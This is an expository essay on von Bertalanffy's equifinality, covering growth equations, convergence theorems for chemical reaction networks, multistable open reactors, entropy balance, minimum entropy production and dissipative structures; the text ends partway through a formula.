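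The link between metabolic rate and growth has since weakened. Biologists still dispute whether metabolic rate rises as the 2/3 or the 3/4 power of weight, or whether any one exponent holds. Krakovská and colleagues point out that within many fish species it rises with an exponent of about 0.9. The growth curves of their two example species, the goby and the Greenland shark, have exponents of about 0.67 and 0.7. They treat the metabolic and growth exponents as separate quantities and suppose that the share of spare energy an animal puts into growth varies with its size. The same growth curve is then compatible with many metabolic exponents. Hatton (2019), in *Linking scaling laws*, reports that some biologists reverse the explanation and hold that metabolic rate adjusts to growth.

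On the second condition, the most important prediction after protein turnover is Pütter's, about temperature. Many cold-blooded animals grow faster at first in warm water but end up smaller. Pütter explained this by supposing that nutrient supply rises roughly linearly with temperature, while consumption doubles with every ten degrees. Critics have cited species in which warmth raises building more than breakdown. Müller and Koster reply that most of those data come from juveniles or tropical species, and that Pütter never predicted a uniform decline. In his illustration, the final length is 9.1 units at 0 °C, 10 at 10 °C and 4.6 at 20 °C. This defence reconciles the model with the counterexamples but weakens the prediction. If warming can make adults larger or smaller depending on the constants, small fish in warm water support the model only where someone has measured those constants independently.

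By Bertalanffy's own standard, the equation had some striking support in rats and humans by 1949, but it has not qualified as a general law of animal growth. Its failures concern the explanation of the curve more than equifinality itself, since the equation gives a fixed final weight for every exponent below 1.

### Other reasons for growth to stop

Biologists also disagree about what the loss term stands for. Pütter meant the decay of tissue the animal had already built, and Müller and Koster quote his description of a cell collapsing into a "pile of rubble". Others have read it as the breakdown of food, or as the energy needed to stay alive. Kearney traces much of the controversy over growth models to this confusion. Dynamic energy budget theory, a widely used successor to Pütter's model, treats growth as assimilation (the intake of usable energy from food) minus the energy used for maintenance.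 Van der Meer (2021) notes that one need not interpret Bertalanffy's equation as a difference between building up and breaking down.

A more serious rival explanation, proposed by the biologists Dustin Marshall and Craig White, is that growth slows because of the disproportionate share of energy that large fish put into eggs. *Should We Care If Models Are Phenomenological or Mechanistic?* (2019), a letter defending the proposal, reports that a simple model of this kind fits fish growth as well as Pütter's and Bertalanffy's models do. It adds that existing theories fail to predict how steeply egg production rises with size. An earlier model, in *Interpreting the Von Bertalanffy Model of Somatic Growth in Fishes* (2004), also explicitly includes the energy used for reproduction. In that model, Bertalanffy's equation describes growth well after maturity but not before, and its constants depend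 on the age at maturity and the investment in reproduction.

The two accounts differ about what fixes adult size. In Pütter's account, geometry forces an animal to stop growing. In the reproductive account, a large animal could keep growing but uses the energy for offspring instead, on a schedule shaped by natural selection. This would help explain why growth slows as animals approach maturity, which Sibly (2020) finds puzzling because selection should, other things being equal, favour growing as fast as possible. Both accounts can produce the same levelling curve, so the growth data that show equifinality are not enough to determine which mechanism fixes the final size.

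### Size without form

The growth equation has a single variable, weight, and does not describe limbs, organs or their positions. Bertalanffy called the development of form the greatest of biological problems and "remote from exact theory", and claimed only a theory of growth as an increase in quantity. Halved sea-urchin embryos show that the two problems differ, because they recover the larva's form without reaching its normal size. The rats in his graph had never lost their form, so their recovery was only one of size.

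Von Bertalanffy hoped to explain form partly through relative growth, the tendency of each organ to grow as its own power of body weight. In data he published with W. J. Pirozynski, the exponent for rats is 0.20 for the brain and 0.82 for the heart. When a rat doubles its weight, its brain therefore becomes about 15 per cent heavier and its heart about 77 per cent heavier. Such rules describe how proportions change as an animal grows, and they imply that rats that reach the same weight will have organs of similar weight. They apply only once the organs exist in the right places, and Driesch's experiment had made it hard to explain how that happens.

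The account of size also has a gap. In the worked example, animals return to 216 grams only because η stays at 3 and κ at 0.5. If a disease permanently raised κ by a tenth, the final weight would fall to 162 grams. Bertalanffy called such constants specific to the species and did not derive them. A vitamin deficiency severe enough to stop growth presumably disturbs the processes that the constants summarise. For the rats to reach normal weight afterwards, those processes had to return to their usual rates, and the equation assumes this recovery without explaining it.

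Jeffrey Baron and colleagues found evidence in 1994 that some of this recovery happens locally. In young rabbits, they infused a growth-suppressing steroid into a single growth plate, the layer of cartilage where a bone lengthens. After the treatment ended, that plate grew faster than normal for its age. Because the drug acted on only one plate, a balance between uptake and breakdown in the whole body cannot explain the rebound. The cartilage itself must have kept some trace of how much growth remained.

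## Whether closed systems really lack equifinality

A lidded cup of coffee is a closed system, but it ends at room temperature whether it starts hot or cold. The Principia Cybernetica Web dictionary entry *Equifinality* reports Bertalanffy's view that equifinality can distinguish organisms from physical devices, and adds that computer models have blurred the distinction. A simple physical object like the cup blurs it too. The example doesn't contradict Bertalanffy's second theorem, but only because the theorem concerns changes in a conserved total. The cup doesn't conserve its energy, since heat passes through its walls, and the amount of coffee, which it does conserve, is the same in both cases.

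### One equilibrium for each total

The sealed flask of A and B behaves in much the same way. With rate constants of 2 per minute from A to B and 1 per minute back, any mixture of 30 units settles at 10 of A and 20 of B. The reason is that free energy can only fall in a closed flask at constant temperature. For a dilute, well-stirred solution, the free energy above its minimum is proportional to

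V = Σ [xᵢ ln(xᵢ/xᵢ*) − xᵢ + xᵢ*],

where *x*ᵢ is the present amount of the *i*-th substance and *x*ᵢ* is its amount at equilibrium. *V* is about 33 for a flask that starts with 30 units of A, 12 for one that starts with 30 of B, and 7 for one that starts with 20 of A and 10 of B. It is zero only at equilibrium.

At equilibrium, each reaction runs forwards as fast as it runs backwards, a condition called detailed balance. In the flask, 20 units a minute then pass each way. Lv, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems*, use this condition to show that *V* falls. If a reaction runs forwards at rate *r*₊ and backwards at rate *r*₋, it changes *V* at the rate −(*r*₊ − *r*₋) ln(*r*₊/*r*₋). The difference and the logarithm are both positive when *r*₊ is larger and both negative when *r*₋ is larger, so their product is positive in either case and *V*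 falls until the two rates of every reaction match.

Reactions in a sealed flask at a uniform temperature must obey detailed balance. Suppose A, B and C could turn into one another in a ring, and the rate constants favoured the direction A to B to C and back to A. The mixture would then circulate forever at constant amounts, and could in principle drive a machine without fuel. Detailed balance rules this out by requiring the product of the three rate constants in one direction to equal the product in the other.

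For given totals, *V* is also bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Lv and colleagues work through an example with a network of three substances that conserves the sum A + 2B + 3C, as it would if B consisted of two units of A and C of three. Every mixture that starts with some of each substance and a sum of 3 ends with half a unit of each.

Some closed systems get stuck before reaching equilibrium. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit in a flask at room temperature for years without noticeably reacting, until a spark turns them into water. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point, because the free energy may have more than one local minimum in systems other than dilute solutions. After any practical length of time, the state of such a system does depend on its history. But this dependence comes from a barrier to change, whereas Bertalanffy's argument concerned conserved totals.

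The fall in free energy drives a closed system towards its equilibrium, which also answers the objection of Rubin and colleagues that nothing does. They are right, however, about disturbances that change the total, because the flask does not return to its old amounts after someone adds more A. Its equilibrium is an attractor only among mixtures with the same total.

### A theorem for flasks and tanks alike

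Cells contain networks of hundreds of reactions, and biochemists seldom know all the rate constants. In 1972 Fritz Horn, Roy Jackson and Martin Feinberg found that some conditions for a unique steady state depend only on the diagram of the reactions. A complex is the combination of substances at one end of a reaction arrow, such as "alcohol + acid". The deficiency of a network is the number of complexes, minus the number of separate pieces in the diagram, minus the number of independent reactions (a reaction and its reverse count once). The reaction that forms an ester has a deficiency of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A network is weakly reversible if, for every reaction, some chain of reactions leads from the products back to the starting materials.

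According to the deficiency-zero theorem, a weakly reversible network with a deficiency of zero has, for each set of totals, exactly one steady state in which all substances are present, whatever the rate constants. Mixtures that start close enough to this state approach it.

The theorem applies to open systems as well. An inflow counts as a reaction that makes a substance from nothing, and an outflow counts as one that turns a substance into nothing. "Nothing" itself counts as a complex. Bertalanffy's tank then has two complexes, one piece and one independent reaction, so its deficiency is zero, like the flask's. His three-substance model of metabolism has four complexes, one piece and three independent reactions, so its deficiency is also zero. If the stored substance in that model cannot be converted back, the network is no longer weakly reversible, so the theorem does not apply, and the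 store grows without limit. The tank has a single steady state because it conserves no total, whereas the flask has one for each total.

These results did not settle whether mixtures that start far from the steady state also converge to it. In 1974 Horn conjectured that they do, provided they contain some of every substance, and mathematicians later named this the global attractor conjecture. It covers all complex-balanced systems, in which the flows into and out of each complex are equal at the steady state. These include every detailed-balanced system and every weakly reversible network of deficiency zero.

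*V* falls in all these systems, but as Wiuf (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Global Attractor Conjecture in a Special Case*, this does not determine what happens at the boundary, where some substance has run out. *V* stays finite there (it is 33 for a flask without B), so it could in principle keep falling while a substance dwindled to nothing. Some mixtures at the boundary never change. For example, if A turns into B only with the help of B, by the reaction A + B ⇌ 2B, a flask of pure A never reacts. To prove the conjecture, mathematicians had to show that a mixture with a little B cannot drift towards such a state.

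For decades they managed this only in special cases, such as networks with a one-piece diagram or three substances, as Feliu (2026) recounts in *Persistence of bounded trajectories in positively transverse reaction networks*. Craciun (2015) set out an approach to the full conjecture in *Toric Differential Inclusions and a Proof of the Global Attractor Conjecture*, and completed the proof in the paper's third version in September 2026. The next month OpenAI proved that in any weakly reversible network, no substance present at the start either dwindles towards zero or grows without limit. D. Siegel and D. MacLean had already shown that the conjecture follows if no substance can dwindle towards zero, so OpenAI's result gives a second proof. Lv and colleagues used that result to prove convergence for detailed-balanced systems, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the whole argument. A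 dilute mixture in a sealed flask that starts with some of every substance therefore provably ends in a state that depends only on its totals.

### A level that does not depend on the total

In 2010 Guy Shinar and Martin Feinberg described networks in which one substance has the same steady level even when a conserved total changes. They called this absolute concentration robustness. Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly reversible mass-action systems have no nontrivial absolute concentration robustness*, give the simplest example, which has two reactions:

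B → A

A + B → 2B

In the first, B turns into A by itself. In the second, B converts A into more B. Neither reaction changes the sum of A and B. If the rate constants are *κ*₁ and *κ*₂, the amount of B changes at the rate

dB/dt = κ₂AB − κ₁B = B(κ₂A − κ₁).

As long as some B is present, the mixture is steady only when A = *κ*₁/*κ*₂, which does not depend on the total amount of A and B. If there is more A than this, B multiplies and uses up the excess. If there is less, B decays into A and makes up the shortfall. With *κ*₁ = 1 and *κ*₂ = 0.1, the steady level of A is 10.

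| Units in all | Final A in the reversible flask | Final A in the two-reaction network | Final B in the two-reaction network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 120 | 40 | 10 | 110 |

If the total is below 10, the network cannot reach that level of A, and all the B disappears. If the total is above 10 and the mixture starts with some B, the network is equifinal in A by Bertalanffy's definition, even when the total changes. Any change in the total appears entirely in the final amount of B, so the 1940 theorem still holds, but the broader 1955 version does not.

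However, a sealed flask left to itself cannot behave like this network. One reaction turns B into A and the other turns A into B, and they cannot both lower the free energy. In a real flask, each reaction also runs backwards, and detailed balance then fixes the ratio of A to B, so doubling the total doubles both. Peng and colleagues proved more generally that, in a weakly reversible network, changing the totals can make the steady level of any substance that belongs to a conserved total arbitrarily low or high. In their numerical example, one substance rises from 0.268 to 14.6 units as the total goes from about 0.5 to 26.

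Robustness of this kind therefore needs at least one irreversible step. Living cells typically power such steps with ATP, the molecule they use as fuel, as in the EnvZ–OmpR system, with which bacteria respond to the saltiness of their surroundings. Energy can also enter without matter. In principle, a lamp could drive the step from B to A in a sealed flask, which would then be closed but not isolated. A closed system can thus hold one substance at a level that does not depend on the total, if energy flows through it.

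The robustness also doesn't last indefinitely. David Anderson, Germán Enciso and Matthew Johnston showed that Shinar and Feinberg's networks eventually stop by chance when modeled molecule by molecule. In the two-reaction example, the last B eventually turns into A, leaving no B to make more. With large numbers of molecules, this can take far longer than any experiment.

### Open reactors with two final states

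Many open systems fail to be equifinal. The physicist Friedrich Schlögl published a standard example in 1972, with two reversible reactions:

A + 2X ⇌ 3X

B ⇌ X

The surroundings hold A and B at fixed levels by adding or removing molecules, so only X varies. Suppose that A and B stay at 6 units each and that every rate constant is 1, except the one for X turning into B, which is 11. Then

dX/dt = 6X² − X³ + 6 − 11X = −(X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3).

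X has steady states at 1, 2 and 3. A reactor that starts with 1.9 units of X falls to 1, and one that starts with 2.1 rises to 3. The state at 2 is unstable because any disturbance grows. The flow from A through X to B is 5 units a minute at X = 1 and 27 at X = 3. The inflows and rate constants are the same in both states, so the starting amount alone determines which of them the reactor reaches.

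Sealing the vessel and no longer replenishing A and B removes this dependence. Because the two reactions are independent, detailed balance holds whatever the rate constants, so the theorem of Lv and colleagues applies. Every mixture of 13 units that contains some of each substance ends with 1 of A, 11 of B and 1 of X. In this example, the closed version has one final state for a given total and the open version has two, the reverse of Bertalanffy's contrast.

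The open reactor also shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on the route by which conditions changed. If X starts at 1 and B is raised from 6 to 6.5, the lower steady state disappears and X climbs to about 3.2. When B goes back to 6, X settles at 3 and does not return to 1 unless B first drops below about 5.6. An ordinary equation of von Bertalanffy's own type produces this hysteresis, because the past affects the reactor only through the present amount of X. Von Bertalanffy thought that hysteresis required a different type of equation.

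Industrial reactors can also have more than one steady state because of heat. One example is a stirred tank with a cold feed and a reaction that gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. Heat production climbs steeply with temperature, then levels off once the reaction consumes nearly all the feed, while heat removal rises linearly. The two can balance at three temperatures: a cold state in which almost nothing reacts, a hot state in which almost everything does, and an unstable state between them. With the same feed and cooling, the tank stays cold if it starts cold but stays hot if operators preheat it enough.

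Other open reactors never reach a steady state. The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a mixture changes colour periodically, can oscillate for as long as fresh reactants are supplied. In a sealed beaker the oscillations die out, because the free energy cannot keep falling forever. These examples are consistent with Bertalanffy's 1940 theorem, given its restrictions, and refute only the broader claim that openness makes a system equifinal. Exchange with the surroundings can stop a total from being conserved, which makes the final state depend less on the initial one. It can also sustain a flow that breaks detailed balance, and then several steady states or none may be stable.

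### Overshoot in a sealed flask

Some open systems also overshoot their steady state, or make a false start by first moving away from it. Von Bertalanffy thought that such behaviour in physiology "may indicate" that the underlying process is open.

A sealed flask can show both overshoot and a false start. Suppose A turns into B and B into C, each with a rate constant of 1 per minute, and both reverse reactions have a rate constant of 0.1 per minute. At equilibrium, 111 units divide into 1 of A, 10 of B and 100 of C. If the flask starts with only A, B overshoots, climbing to about 40 after a minute and then falling to 10, because at first B forms faster than it turns into C. If the flask starts with 91 units of A and 20 of B, B makes a false start, rising before it falls to 10.

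Bertalanffy's one-substance tank, however, is open and can never overshoot, because its level slows as it approaches 20 litres and stops there. Overshoot requires at least two changing quantities, which an open or a closed system can have. Repeated swings around the final level would be better evidence of an energy supply, because detailed balance rules them out in a sealed mixture close to equilibrium.

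### Where the difference between two starts goes

There is a better argument for Bertalanffy's contrast than the one he gave, but it concerns isolated systems. A system's microscopic state is the exact position and velocity of every particle in it. In classical mechanics, two different microscopic states of an isolated system cannot turn into the same one.

Liouville's theorem extends this from single states to sets of states. It applies to a space in which each point stands for one microscopic state, with an axis for every position and every momentum. As an isolated system evolves, a set of possible starting states may stretch, fold and spread into threads, but its volume in this space stays the same. A large set of starting states therefore cannot contract into a small set of final ones.

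Yet isolated systems appear to converge. A gas that starts in either half of an insulated box spreads evenly through the whole box, and its final density and temperature are the same in both cases. But if the velocity of every molecule were exactly reversed, the gas would return to the half it started in. The motion of the individual molecules still differs between the two cases, though density and temperature don't show it.

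Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, concludes that a system can lose information about its initial conditions only by passing it on to something else. Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in physics, illustrates this. A gas fills two chambers connected by a small door. The demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and shuts it against those from the left, until all the gas is in the left chamber. The gas ends up there wherever its molecules started, so the gas taken alone has converged. But the demon had to register where each molecule came from. Its memory now holds the information that the gas has lost, so the demon and the gas together have not converged.

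The demon could repeat this with a new gas only if it had blank memory to spare or erased what it had stored. Erasing a bit sets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, which again merges two states into one. The difference between them must pass into the surroundings as heat. According to Landauer's principle, the minimum heat per bit is *k*T ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Samengo gives a larger figure, *k*T. Any system that keeps reaching the same state from different starts therefore needs a regular supply of something ordered, such as blank memory or food, and a way to dispose of something disordered.

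Bertalanffy's tank fits this account well. If one tank started with 100 litres and another started empty, meters on the drains would show that exactly 100 litres more had left the first. An organism, too, takes in food and gives off waste and heat, so it can get rid of the traces of how it began.

The sealed flask also has such means. A flask that starts with 30 units of A converts 20 of them into B, and one that starts with 30 units of B converts 10 of them into A. If the change from A to B gives off heat, the first flask warms its surroundings and the second cools them. The two flasks end up in the same state but leave their surroundings in different ones. The microscopic argument separates isolated systems from all others, which groups the closed flask with the organism.

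The argument does not show that isolated systems lack equifinality in Bertalanffy's sense either. He defined the term for quantities such as concentrations, which normally converge in an insulated flask too, if its mass and energy are the same each time. An open tank also does not converge in microscopic detail, since its molecules keep moving and the next run will not reproduce their arrangement. The contrast looks sharp only if one describes the isolated system by its particles and the open one by bulk quantities.

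For amounts and temperatures, equifinality depends on which quantities the system conserves. If only one steady state is compatible with the conserved totals, and the system reaches it, the final state depends on the initial state only through those totals. Opening the system makes it more equifinal only if some quantity is then no longer conserved. A halved sea-urchin embryo is an example. It is open because it exchanges gases with the water, but it does not feed until it is a larva. Until then it builds its body from the material of the egg, which is a nearly fixed stock. A half embryo has only half of this material, so it becomes a smaller larva. Conservation does not limit the embryo's form in this way, but it also does not explain how the embryo recovers that form.

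## Order in open systems, from Schrödinger to Prigogine

Vitalists had a second argument besides the halved embryo. Matter left to itself becomes disordered, but an egg develops into a highly ordered animal, so life seemed to escape the second law of thermodynamics. Von Bertalanffy thought the theory of open systems answered both arguments. An organism is not isolated, so it can lower its entropy by passing entropy to its surroundings. The physics of this exchange is also relevant to equifinality, because it helps explain why some systems have one steady state and others have several.

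### Negative entropy

The Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1944), in *What is Life?*, asked how an organism avoids decaying into equilibrium. The obvious answer is that it eats, drinks and breathes. But an adult's content of matter and energy stays constant, and Schrödinger could not see what it gained by exchanging one nitrogen atom, or one calorie, for another. His own answer was that everything an organism does produces entropy, and that it stays alive by drawing "negative entropy" from its environment. He relied on Ludwig Boltzmann's relation

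entropy = k log D,

where *D* measures the disorder of the atoms and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Since log(1/*D*) is −log *D*, entropy with a minus sign is a measure of order. Animals, on this account, take in order as complex organic compounds and return the material in a degraded form. Plants get their supply from sunlight.

Other physicists objected, and Schrödinger replied in a later note that he would have discussed free energy if he had been writing only for physicists, but that lay readers would have confused it with energy. He also accepted a correction from the physicist F. Simon, who had pointed out that people cannot live on charcoal or diamond, although these too are highly ordered. Schrödinger conceded that the energy content of food matters, because the body has to replace the heat it gives off. He added that the body disposes of its surplus entropy by giving off this heat.

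### The entropy balance

Ilya Prigogine, a physical chemist in Brussels, expressed the same idea as a balance:

dS = dₑS + dᵢS.

Here d*S* is the change in a system's entropy. The term dₑ*S* is the entropy that crosses the boundary with heat and matter, and it can be positive or negative. The term dᵢ*S* is the entropy that irreversible processes produce inside, and it is never negative. In an isolated system dₑ*S* is zero, so the entropy cannot fall. A system in a steady state exports entropy as fast as it produces it. If a system exports entropy faster than it produces it, its entropy falls. *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium* (2011) credits Prigogine, Lars Onsager and others with extending the second law in this way to systems in local equilibrium, in which each small region has a definite temperature and entropy, though these values differ between regions.

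A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat. At a body temperature of 310 kelvin (37 °C), this heat removes entropy at a rate of 100/310, or about 0.32 joules per kelvin every second. If the person burns glucose, the exchange of matter removes about 0.01 more, because the carbon dioxide and liquid water that leave have slightly more entropy than the glucose and oxygen that entered. The body therefore produces and exports about 0.33 joules per kelvin each second, or about 29,000 over a day, which is roughly the entropy that 23 kilograms of ice gain in melting. The surrounding air, at 293 kelvin, gains about 0.35 each second, because the same heat adds more entropy at a lower temperature. The person's entropy stays constant while the total rises, as the second law requires.

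These figures support Simon's correction. About 97 per cent of the entropy leaves as heat, and the difference in order between food and waste accounts for very little of it. A 70-kilogram person who could not lose that heat would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour.

The entropy balance shows that order can increase, but not why it does. A 200-gram cup of coffee that cools from 80 to 20 °C loses about 156 joules per kelvin of entropy, while the room gains about 171. Yet the coffee becomes no better organised. According to Rubin and colleagues, Robert Rosen thought the crucial idea in Schrödinger's book was the "code-script", the hereditary plan that an organism carries in its molecules, rather than negative entropy. Bertalanffy also saw that an explanation was missing, and wrote in the 1960s that physicists knew of no law by which self-maintaining open systems should form in a soup of organic compounds.

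### Minimum entropy production

Maximum entropy identifies the equilibrium of an isolated system. Prigogine looked for a quantity that would identify a steady state in the same way, and in 1945 he formulated the theorem of minimum entropy production, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Prigogine, Ilya*. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a system settles into the state with the lowest rate of entropy production that its surroundings allow.

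The theorem concerns flows, such as heat or electric current, and the forces that drive them, such as differences in temperature or voltage. Suppose there are two forces, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and two flows, *J*₁ and *J*₂. Close to equilibrium, the flows are proportional to the forces:

J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂

J₂ = L₂₁X₁ + L₂₂X₂.

Prigogine assumed that the coefficients are constant and that *L*₁₂ = *L*₂₁, a symmetry that Onsager had established in 1931. The rate of entropy production, σ, is the sum of each flow times its force:

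σ = L₁₁X₁² + 2L₁₂X₁X₂ + L₂₂X₂².

If the surroundings fix *X*₁ and leave *X*₂ free, the slope of σ with respect to *X*₂ is 2(*L*₁₂*X*₁ + *L*₂₂*X*₂), which equals 2*J*₂. Entropy production is therefore lowest exactly where *J*₂ is zero. This is also the steady state, because a flow has to stop if nothing outside the system sustains it.

An electrical circuit makes a simple test. Bruers, Maes and Netočný, in *On the validity of entropy production principles for linear electrical circuits*, use several. Suppose a 12-volt battery drives current through a 2-ohm and a 1-ohm resistor in series, and a capacitor sits across the 1-ohm resistor. If *U* is the voltage on the capacitor, the resistors give off

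U²/1 + (12 − U)²/2

watts of heat. If both have the same temperature, the circuit produces entropy in proportion to this heat. The heat is 72 watts at 0 volts, 54 at 2, 48 at 4, 54 at 6 and 144 at 12. The lowest value is at 4 volts, where 4 amperes pass through each resistor and the capacitor neither charges nor discharges.

The voltage follows the same kind of equation as the water in Bertalanffy's tank, so it ends at 4 volts from any start. The theorem explains why. Entropy production plotted against voltage is a parabola with a single lowest point, and entropy production keeps falling for as long as the voltage changes. The lowest point is therefore the only steady state, and it is stable. Entropy production falls to a minimum here, as free energy does in a sealed flask.

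### Where the theorem fails

The physicist Edwin Jaynes objected in 1980 that the theorem fails if the resistors have different temperatures. If the 1-ohm resistor is at 300 kelvin and the 2-ohm resistor at 600, entropy production is lowest at 2.4 volts, but the capacitor still settles at 4 volts.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, had found a simpler counterexample in 1975. If a 12-volt battery is connected to a coil and a 3-ohm resistor, the coil delays the current, which rises from zero to 4 amperes while the heat output rises from zero to 48 watts. Entropy production is lowest at the start and highest in the steady state. Bruers and colleagues attribute the difference to time reversal, which changes the sign of currents but leaves voltages the same. The theorem holds in general only for quantities that stay the same. The current in the coil also obeys the tank equation and reaches 4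 amperes from any starting value, so a system can be equifinal without minimising entropy production.

Chemical reactions cause a further problem, because most run too far from equilibrium for their rates to be proportional to the forces that drive them. Suppose the surroundings hold substances A and B at fixed levels, A turns reversibly into X and X into B, and every rate constant is 1. The steady level of X is then halfway between the levels of A and B. With A at 5.5 and B at 4.5, X settles at 5, and entropy production would be lowest with X at 4.99, so the theorem is nearly exact. With A at 9 and B at 1, X still settles at 5, but entropy production would be lowest with X at about 3.93.

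Bertalanffy warned that the theorem "does not define the steady state" of chemical reaction systems and holds only under restrictive conditions. He added that some biologists still took it for granted. He concluded that thermodynamics had no criterion for steady states comparable to maximum entropy for equilibrium. His own proof of equifinality did not need one, since it relied on rate equations.

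Landauer also raised a wider objection about systems with two stable states, such as the reactors described earlier. Random disturbances occasionally carry such a system from one state to the other, and the time it spends in each depends on how easily it crosses in each direction. The system is like a particle moving between two valleys. If someone heats one slope of the ridge between them, the particle climbs that slope more easily and spends more of its time in the other valley, even though nothing has changed at the bottom of either. Therefore, no quantity that describes only the neighbourhood of the two states, including their entropy production, can determine which state is more probable. At equilibrium, where the temperature is uniform, comparing the free energies of the two states is enough. In his survey *Stability in the dissipative steady state*, Landauer (1978) stressed that noise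 influences driven systems more strongly than systems at equilibrium.

### Patterns that need a flow

Prigogine introduced the term "dissipative structure" for an ordered pattern that arises far from equilibrium and lasts only while the system dissipates energy. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) lists his four conditions: the system must exchange energy or matter with its surroundings, be far from equilibrium, export entropy, and have nonlinear processes, with feedback that amplifies small fluctuations.

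Bénard convection occurs in a thin layer of liquid between a hot plate below and a cooler plate above. If the difference in temperature is small, the liquid stays still and conducts the heat. The warm liquid at the bottom is lighter and tends to rise, but viscosity slows it and it loses heat on the way. Convection starts when the Rayleigh number,

Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ),

exceeds about 1,708. Here Δ*T* is the difference in temperature, *d* is the depth of the layer, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the liquid's thermal expansion, ν is its viscosity divided by its density, and κ is the rate at which heat diffuses through it. A layer of water 5 millimetres deep needs a difference of about 1 °C, and a layer half as deep needs about 8 °C. Above the threshold, the liquid turns over in parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep.

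The plates let heat through but no matter, so the layer is a closed system. This kind of order therefore needs a flow of energy, but the system need not be open in Bertalanffy's sense. At the same plate temperatures, the rolls carry more heat and produce more entropy than the still liquid would, the opposite of what minimum entropy production would suggest.

The oscillating Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction needs a chemical imbalance rather than a temperature difference. In an acid solution, bromate oxidises malonic acid with a metal catalyst such as cerium. The intermediate bromous acid speeds up its own production until other steps release bromide, which suppresses it. Once the bromide runs low, the cycle can start again. If the solution is stirred, it all changes colour together, while in a thin unstirred layer waves of colour can spread as rings or spirals. The reaction behaves this way only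 within certain concentration ranges.

### Several outcomes from nearly the same start

In an ideal convection layer, the liquid at a given spot can go either up or down, because reversing every roll gives an equally good pattern. Let *u* be the upward speed at that spot, and let ε measure how far the heating is above the threshold. In suitable units, a standard simplified equation for the start of convection is

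du/dt = εu − u³.

Below the threshold ε is negative, and *u* returns to zero from any starting value, so the layer is equifinal. Above the threshold, a still layer is unstable and *u* approaches either √ε or −√ε. With ε = 1, a layer that starts at 0.001 ends at 1 and a layer that starts at −0.001 ends at −1. This is multifinality, in which similar starting points lead to different final states. In a real layer, random motion of the molecules or slightly uneven heating can determine the direction.

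The pattern can also depend on the system's history. In 1965 Donald Coles studied a liquid between two cylinders, one of which rotated inside the other, and found at least twenty different flow patterns at a single speed. The pattern that appeared depended on how he had brought the cylinders up to that speed.

Some features of these systems remain equifinal. The depth of the layer largely fixes the width of the convection rolls, for example, although their direction varies from run to run. But a halved sea-urchin embryo reliably produces one body plan. Energy flow and nonlinearity can explain how a uniform material acquires a pattern, but the embryo must also have something that excludes the other patterns.

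### Doubts about a general theory

Prigogine received the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on non-equilibrium thermodynamics, "particularly the theory of dissipative structures" (Nobel Foundation, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1977*). But many physicists doubted that the theory explained the patterns.

Prigogine and his colleagues tried to extend thermodynamics to states far from equilibrium. They argued that a quantity they called the excess entropy shows whether a steady state is stable, much as falling free energy does for equilibrium. *The "Excess Entropy" around Nonequilibrium Steady States* gives an explicit counterexample. The critical notes *Ilya Prigogine* report that his stability criteria fail except very near equilibrium. They also point out that his book with Grégoire Nicolis on self-organisation has almost five hundred pages but only four graphs of real data, and never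 compares its models with experiments.

In Prigogine's theory, a pattern forms when the uniform state becomes unstable. But *Dissipative structures* recounts that in 1987 the biologist Arthur Winfree pointed out a difficulty with Prigogine's favourite chemical example: the Belousov–Zhabotinsky mixture can be stable while uniform and quiet, and still produce waves after a large enough disturbance. Two dishes with the same contents can therefore behave differently if only one has been disturbed.

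In *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life*, Anderson and Stein (1981) went further and doubted that stable dissipative structures exist in inanimate systems. A crystal is rigid because its atoms hold one another in place, so a push at one end moves the other. They found no comparable rigidity in driven systems, whose patterns tend to become chaotic and owe much of their regularity to the walls of the apparatus. For example, a laboratory laser needs carefully placed mirrors to keep to a single mode of oscillation, and natural lasers in space don't seem to select a single mode.

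Anderson and Stein's argument is convincing against a close analogy with crystals, but their stronger claim is doubtful. Jupiter's Great Red Spot is a storm with no container walls, yet astronomers have watched it for well over a century. Anderson and Stein also accepted that life is a stable dissipative structure in at least one sense, since it keeps its form by producing entropy. They question whether one thermodynamic principle can predict which pattern will appear, but they don't dispute the entropy balance or deny that convection and chemical waves occur.

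### Newer work on driven systems

Some authors still look for such a principle, often in maximum dissipation. Moroz and Chong (2026), in *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems*, describe evolution as steps from cells to multicellular organisms to societies, each of which opens new sources of energy and speeds up dissipation. This may be a fair description of the history of life, but it is weak evidence for a law. Bruers and colleagues found that the principles of minimum and maximum entropy production both follow from the theory of small fluctuations near equilibrium, and that the choice of variables determines which applies. They consider all attempts to justify either principle exactly beyond that range highly doubtful.

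Maes (2026), in *Entropy and Frenesy*, argues that one needs to know a system's frenesy as well as its entropy production. Frenesy measures how much happens in a system regardless of direction, such as how often its molecules jump or how long they wait between jumps. Driving a system can destabilise a uniform state or stabilise a pattern that could not exist at equilibrium, and in Maes's account frenesy determines which of the possible patterns appears. This is close to Landauer's point that the ease of crossing between states matters as well as the states themselves.

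The physicist Jeremy England proposed a different link between dissipation and order, called dissipative adaptation. Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, set out its central formula. Suppose an external drive, such as an oscillating field, acts on a system that can go from one starting state to either of two final states. The ratio of their probabilities after a given time is

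P₁/P₂ = e^(−(E₁ − E₂)/kT) × (R₁/R₂) × (⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩₂ / ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩₁).

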